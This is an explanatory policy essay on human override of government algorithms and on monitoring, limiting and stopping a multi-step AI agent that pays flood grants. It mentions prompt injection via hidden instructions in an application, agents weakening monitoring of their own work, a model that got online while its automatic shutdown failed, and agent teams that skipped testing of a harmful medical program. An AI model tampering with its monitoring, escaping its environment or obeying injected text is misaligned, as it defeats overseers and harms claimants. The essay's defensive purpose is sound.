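Requiring people to justify changes in writing discourages careless changes, but it can discourage good ones too. In the opening example, caseworkers make 60 good changes and 45 bad ones, and 85 errors remain. If a new form deterred a third of the bad changes and a sixth of the good ones, the number of errors would fall to 80. If it deterred a third of both, the number would rise to 90.

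If caseworkers have to fill in a form only when they disagree with a system's result, agreeing is easier. An agency could instead require a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where the caseworker agreed. Allegheny's experience suggests that a moderate obstacle need not stop people from overriding a system. Screeners there needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case, but they still left about a third of these cases uninvestigated.

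*Penalties for disagreeing.* A judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice takes the blame alone if the release goes wrong, while a judge who followed the advice can cite it in their defence. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges using the advice to protect themselves from blame.

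Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

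Supervisors can also reverse an override. In June 2017, a risk tool that American immigration officers used in detention decisions stopped recommending release. Officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people. Changing the tool therefore changed the policy in practice, even though every officer could still formally disagree with its recommendations.

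### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies require.

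The second objection is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a questionable algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a system the public might otherwise have rejected. When the system harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who failed to correct it. An ineffective override can therefore be worse than no override, because it removes the pressure to fix or abandon the system.

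Green would put the burden on institutions instead of individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the system without approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues against relying on oversight when tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

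For the allowance program, the agency could take 400 old claims for which a panel of doctors has settled the right rate, and show caseworkers a wrong result in 100 of them. This would directly measure how often caseworkers override wrong results and how often they override right ones. But they would probably be more alert than in their daily work, because they would know it was a test and errors would be unusually common. Slipping a few settled claims into that work each month would give a more realistic measure.

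A failed test would leave open what to do next. Green would treat it as a reason to doubt whether the agency should use the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues observe that the city they studied could substantially reduce missed hearings and new arrests by automating release decisions. The choice depends partly on whether the system alone does better than officials alone, and partly on whether anyone can measure success. Success is easier to measure for bail in that city, where the law had one narrow aim, than for a disability allowance, where no single later event proves the award was right.

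### Reasons to keep an imperfect override

One reply to Green is that some reviewers have information the system lacks. The best bail judges seem to have used such information well, and an Australian home-care assessor may know that a daughter who provides daily help is about to move away. This is a better argument for allowing overrides based on specific kinds of missing information than for a general power to disagree. An agency could ask caseworkers who override the system to state the fact it lacked.

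Another reply is that people are owed more than accuracy. Green acknowledges the argument that justice requires officials to treat each person as an individual, and that a decision by formula can offend a person's dignity. A claimant may reasonably want someone to hear him out even if the award stays the same. He can also hold an official to account if that official can change the result, whereas one who can only read it out will send him elsewhere.

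These are good reasons for a caseworker to talk to the claimant, but they do little to justify checking his file without speaking to him. He gains no dignity from a caseworker he never meets, and telling him that a person reviewed his case is misleading if she spent 40 seconds on it. Poor reviews also harm people. In the example where caseworkers wrongly change 8 per cent of correct results, 12 more people get a wrong decision than if the program had worked alone.

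An agency can avoid much of this conflict by choosing which cases people review. Suppose the caseworkers review only the 200 claimants who ask for it, instead of all 1,000, and 50 of those 200 have a wrong result. With the same skills as before, the caseworkers correct 30 errors and change 12 correct results to wrong ones. This leaves 82 wrong results in total, compared with 112 when they reviewed everyone.

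The improvement comes entirely from the higher share of errors among people who complain. The other 50 errors remain, so the agency would still need to search for them by sampling.

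## How to monitor and stop an AI agent that acts in many steps

An official who reviews only an AI agent's final answer can miss the step that decided the case, such as the missed deadline in the disability claim. By the time the official sees that answer, the agent may also have changed records or moved money.

Suppose an agency pays $1,000 grants to households after a flood, and an agent handles each application from start to finish. The agent replaces one applicant's bank details with an old account from another register. If it then recommends refusing the grant, an official can reject the recommendation, but the old account will still be in her record. If the agent approves and pays the grant, the official can review the payment only after it has gone to the wrong account.

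### One grant from application to payment

Two government documents cover most of the safeguards such an agent needs: the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* and the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published in June 2026. The table applies their main ideas to the flood grant.

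| What the agent does | What could go wrong | Safeguard | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the application | A document contains hidden instructions to the agent | Permission to read files but not to change them | Nothing to undo |
| Looks up the applicant | It opens other people's records | Access to this applicant's records only | Not if private data gets out |
| Asks for evidence | It sets a deadline she can't meet | No refusal for silence until a person has phoned her | Partly, with a second message |
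| Corrects her record | It overwrites a correct entry | Approval for new bank details, and a saved copy of the old ones | Yes, from the copy |
| Orders the payment | It pays the wrong person or amount | Spending cap, approval and a delay | Yes, until the money leaves |
| Closes the case | She has nowhere to report a mistake | A simple way for staff to reopen it | Yes |

Limited permissions prevent harm even when nobody is watching. The Canadian guide recommends that agents only be able to read and draft by default, and that they get permission to send or change something only for the step that needs it. The agency also has to know how its other software will react to the agent's actions. In one of the guide's case studies, an agent that was supposed only to draft replies starts closing cases during a busy period, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved.

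A spending cap limits the damage when an agent makes faulty payments quickly. If the flood agent normally makes 20 payments a minute, or 1,200 an hour, the agency might cap it at 1,500 an hour. If the agent got stuck in a loop and made 200 payments a minute, it would reach the cap in seven and a half minutes. But the cap would never stop an agent that paid the wrong people at the normal speed. A limit of one grant per bank account would catch some of those errors.

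Having a person approve each payment in advance is the most obvious safeguard, but it takes a lot of staff time. DTA lists payments and entitlements among the sensitive actions that a person would approve in advance. Canada's guide recommends a confirmation step whenever an agent spends money, sends something or updates a record, unless the likely impact is low and the action is trivial to reverse. At 20 payments a minute and two minutes per approval, the agency would need 40 people approving payments all day. With only ten, either grants would be delayed or staff would approve them without proper checks. To save time, staff could approve unusual payments individually, such as those to a newly changed bank account, and the rest in batches after checking the totals and a sample. Batch approval will miss some errors, so the agency should also hold each payment for a while before releasing it.

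Logs show what happened at every step. Canada's guide says they should record which tools the agent used, when, with what outcome and with whose approval. To protect privacy, it recommends recording the exact values an agent entered only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. A payment agent surely meets that condition, because without those values an investigator could see that the agent changed an applicant's bank details but not which account it entered.

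Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring of their own work, so the logs, caps and stop command should all be outside the agent's reach.

The agency also needs a way to pay people while the agent is off. A caseworker who takes 15 minutes per grant can handle four an hour, so matching the agent's 1,200 an hour would take 300 caseworkers. If the agency has only 30, it can pay a tenth of the usual number and needs to decide in advance who comes first, perhaps families without shelter. Canada's guide suggests that experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand to compare the results, which would also keep staff in practice.

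### How 812 payments get through

Suppose a software update makes the agent misread a register, so that some of its payments go to people who do not qualify. Staff notice after 30 minutes. They spend 10 minutes discussing whether the problem is real and then give the stop command, which takes 35 seconds to work. The number of payments made in that time is:

- 20 × (30 + 10 + 35/60) ≈ 812

The agent sends 600 payments before anyone notices the problem, 200 during the discussion, and only about 12 after the command to stop. If one payment in ten is wrong, about 81 households receive money that the agency may later ask them to return.

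The table shows how many payments would leave if the agency changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Payments that leave |
|---|---|
| None | 812 |
| The stop command works instantly | 800 |
| Staff pause payments first and discuss the problem afterwards | 612 |
| Staff notice the fault after 5 minutes | 312 |
| The agency holds each payment for 30 minutes | 212 |
| The agency holds each payment for an hour | 0 |

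The 35 seconds come from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes how the company stops models on its research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the system refuses the next time a task on the stop list requests output from a model. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the wait. For the flood agency, a perfect switch would save 12 payments, so its money would be better spent on earlier detection or a delay.

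How early staff detect a fault depends on what they check. Suppose they recheck one payment in 20, chosen at random, as soon as the agent orders it. If they recognise every wrong payment they check, the agent will have made 20 wrong payments on average by the time they find one. This average is the same for common and rare faults, but rare faults take longer to find. If the agent orders 20 payments a minute, staff will find a fault after about 10 minutes on average when one payment in ten is wrong, and after about 100 minutes when one in a hundred is wrong. Automatic alarms can be faster for faults with a visible pattern, such as 15 grants to a street where only three houses flooded.

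Delaying payments works only if the stop command also freezes those still waiting. A system like Control Room stops a model from producing anything more, but would not recall orders the agent had already placed with a bank. The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes to find the fault and act on it, so a one-hour hold does little about an error that nobody notices for a week.

The delay is hard on applicants, some of whom need money for a bed that night. The agency could send each applicant $200 at once and hold the other $800 for a day. In the example, the agency would then pay out about $162,000 before the stop instead of $812,000.

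### Alarms that nobody acts on

The figure of 35 seconds assumes that the stop command works. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (September 2026) reported an automatic shutdown that failed. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours. At the flood agency's pace, an agent would make 300 payments before the alarm and 3,000 after it. An agency should therefore regularly test the whole sequence, from the alarm to the frozen payment, and have a second way to stop payments, such as a call to the bank.

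If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system is designed to refuse all requests for model output until Control Room is working again. A grant payment system could similarly require fresh permission for every payment. But a broken control would then hold up every payment, including the correct ones, so the manual fallback would be more important.

Staff also need a rule for alarms they can't explain. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is useful because it stops the process when staff are unsure, but 30 minutes is too long for the flood agent unless a delay is holding the payments, because the agent would send another 600 in that time.

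It is better to pause the agent as soon as an alarm goes off. If the alarm is false, about 200 households get their money ten minutes late, which is less harmful than making 200 suspect payments if the alarm is real. But this is true only if false alarms are fairly rare, because six an hour, with a ten-minute pause each time, would shut the programme down.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) notes that American lawmakers have been pushing for AI kill switches. The Governance Institute of Australia argues that a kill switch should be "the option of last resort". That is sensible advice about switching off the whole agent, which would leave thousands of applications half finished, but bad advice about pausing payments while the agent goes on reading applications and answering questions. An agency that can only switch off the whole agent will hesitate to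 do so, so it should be able to stop each kind of action separately.

### When several agents share the work

The agency might divide the work on the grant among several agents, with one to read applications, one to check eligibility and one to pay. Each could do its part correctly while none checked whether the right people were getting money.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software projects. In one task, AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but meeting both goals was impossible. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

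In one comparison, a team of AI agents and a single agent each built a program to detect sepsis. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but for much less in a second task, building a news recommender.

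Having the agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy combined written safety goals with a lead agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. The study tested only Claude models and did not involve public payments, so a benefits agency would have to test whether the remedy works on its own system.

DTA describes a similar role, a "supervisor agent" that pauses work for approvals and can trigger a kill switch. For the flood grants, such an agent could compare the list of payments with the map of flooded streets. If it runs on the same model as the other agents, though, it may misread the register in the same way. It is useful as an extra check, but a person should still be able to stop the payments without it.

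### What Australia and Canada require

The two governments recommend similar controls, but they differ in detail and in legal force.

| | Australia's addendum | Canada's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A person in or on the loop, and continuous monitoring | A person confirms steps that spend, send or change records, with an exception for minor, reversible ones |
| Stopping | Minimum technical requirements for kill switches | A way to pause and disable the agent from outside it, and a recovery plan |
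| Escalation | Documented escalation pathways | A documented path, and a stand-in when the responsible person is away |
| Accountability | A person answers for the agents' decisions, even across several agents | A named owner, and a way to pause the agent if ownership is unclear |
| Status | Guidance that agencies are "expected to apply" | Guidance, alongside a binding directive on automated decisions |

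Canada's rules on ownership are more practical. Under the Canadian guide, when the official in charge of an agent leaves the post, the agency should pause the agent, switch it off or give it a new owner. Otherwise, if the official in charge of the flood agent moved to another department in March, an alarm in April could go to an inbox nobody reads. The guide also suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent and fix a problem. Managers could discover the unread inbox by measuring this in a drill.

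When an agent is retired, DTA's addendum tells agencies to make sure that its tools and logs are "properly removed or repurposed", while Canada's guide tells them to archive the records they are required to keep. If an applicant appeals a year later, the log may be the only evidence of what the agent did. The addendum mentions record-keeping elsewhere, but an agency that read only the shutdown rule might delete logs it should keep.

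The Australian addendum as a whole is best-practice guidance, though it looks stricter because DTA tells agencies what they "must" do on human oversight and accountability and on continuous monitoring. Dundas Lawyers, a law firm, explains that agencies have to satisfy the required criteria to meet the underlying technical standard, but that the explanatory notes below each criterion are not mandatory.

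If the addendum works the same way, agencies may not have to include a kill switch. The Australian Government requires them to build in fail-safes, but kill switches appear only in the list below that criterion. An agency could therefore argue that automatic rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, is enough. Approvals that agents cannot bypass are only recommended, with a "should", although they are probably the most important safeguard for an agent that moves money.

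Australia sets firmer duties in a separate policy on the use of AI in government. APS Academy, which trains public servants, explains that each agency must name a senior official to carry out the policy, assign an owner to every AI use the policy covers, and share a register of these uses with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The government can therefore find out who is responsible for the flood agent, but the register alone would not show whether that person can stop it.

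Under Canada's non-binding guide, departments should check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. The directive would probably apply to the flood agent, and the guide lists grants as a high-impact area, so a person might have to make the final decision. The binding directive therefore covers the final decision, but the emails and record changes that lead up to it are mostly left to guidance.

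### Who watches after the launch

Both documents call for monitoring for as long as an agent is in use, but many public bodies are badly organised to provide it. Schmitz and colleagues found that compliance units in Germany tend to step back after approving a project, even though they can veto it. Only one of the six officials they interviewed knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

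Relations with these units were often adversarial, and some officials reduced the scope of a project before showing it to them. Projects went better when compliance experts joined the team building the system.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the department using an agent must do much of the daily oversight, because an agent produces too many events to refer each one to a separate unit. They recommend keeping some central oversight, since the agent may influence the judgement of staff who work with it every day. They also recommend designing the controls with those staff. A caseworker can act on a report that "40 grants went to streets that did not flood" much more easily than on a chart of the agent's error messages.

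Time is another obstacle. The officials said their colleagues already had heavy workloads and saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. If the flood agency expects caseworkers to monitor the agent between other tasks, they may easily take 30 minutes to notice a fault.

### Who should hold the stop command

The person who controls a stop command can misuse it. A minister could use it to hold back grants from a district that votes for the opposition, or refuse to use it on a faulty agent because stopping the agent before an election would be embarrassing. Ministers have a further reason to leave a faulty agent running where the government judges them by how fast they adopt agents, as in the United Arab Emirates.

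The agency could give the stop command to one official who knows the programme well. She can act within seconds, and everyone knows who is responsible. But she may be asleep when the alarm goes off, and a minister who influences her career needs to pressure only one person.

Requiring two officials to act jointly to stop an agent makes it harder for a minister to have it stopped for political reasons, because he has to persuade both. It also makes a necessary stop slower. If each official independently answers the phone within five minutes 90 per cent of the time, both answer 81 per cent of the time, whereas at least one would answer 99 per cent of the time if either could act alone. The rule also makes it easier for a minister to keep a faulty agent running, since he needs only one official to refuse to stop it.

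An independent body, such as an audit office, is harder for a minister to influence in either direction. But it would need trained staff on call, and they would know less about flood grants than the people who run them. If it took two hours to reach a decision, the agent would send another 2,400 payments in that time. The body might also be too willing to stop the agent, because it would not have to deal with the families waiting for money.

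These drawbacks are much smaller if the agency uses different rules for stopping and restarting. Either of two duty officials could pause payments alone, but both would have to agree to restart them. Restarting has the stricter rule because a wrongful restart can send out money that the agency never gets back, while a wrongful pause delays correct grants. The independent body would then review any pause that lasted more than a day. If payments are also held for 24 hours, even a body that needs two hours can act in time.

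The agency still has to decide what happens if the independent body does not reach a decision. If payments resume automatically, a faulty agent starts again. If they stay frozen, a minister who wants them stopped could prolong the freeze by delaying the body's work. A reasonable compromise is to pay only grants that a caseworker has checked, starting with the most urgent.

A minister could still order a longer suspension for policy reasons, but should have to publish the order with those reasons, as Australian law requires when the government overrules the central bank. The same rule should cover the spending cap. Otherwise the minister could stop the agent without publishing reasons by setting the cap to zero.
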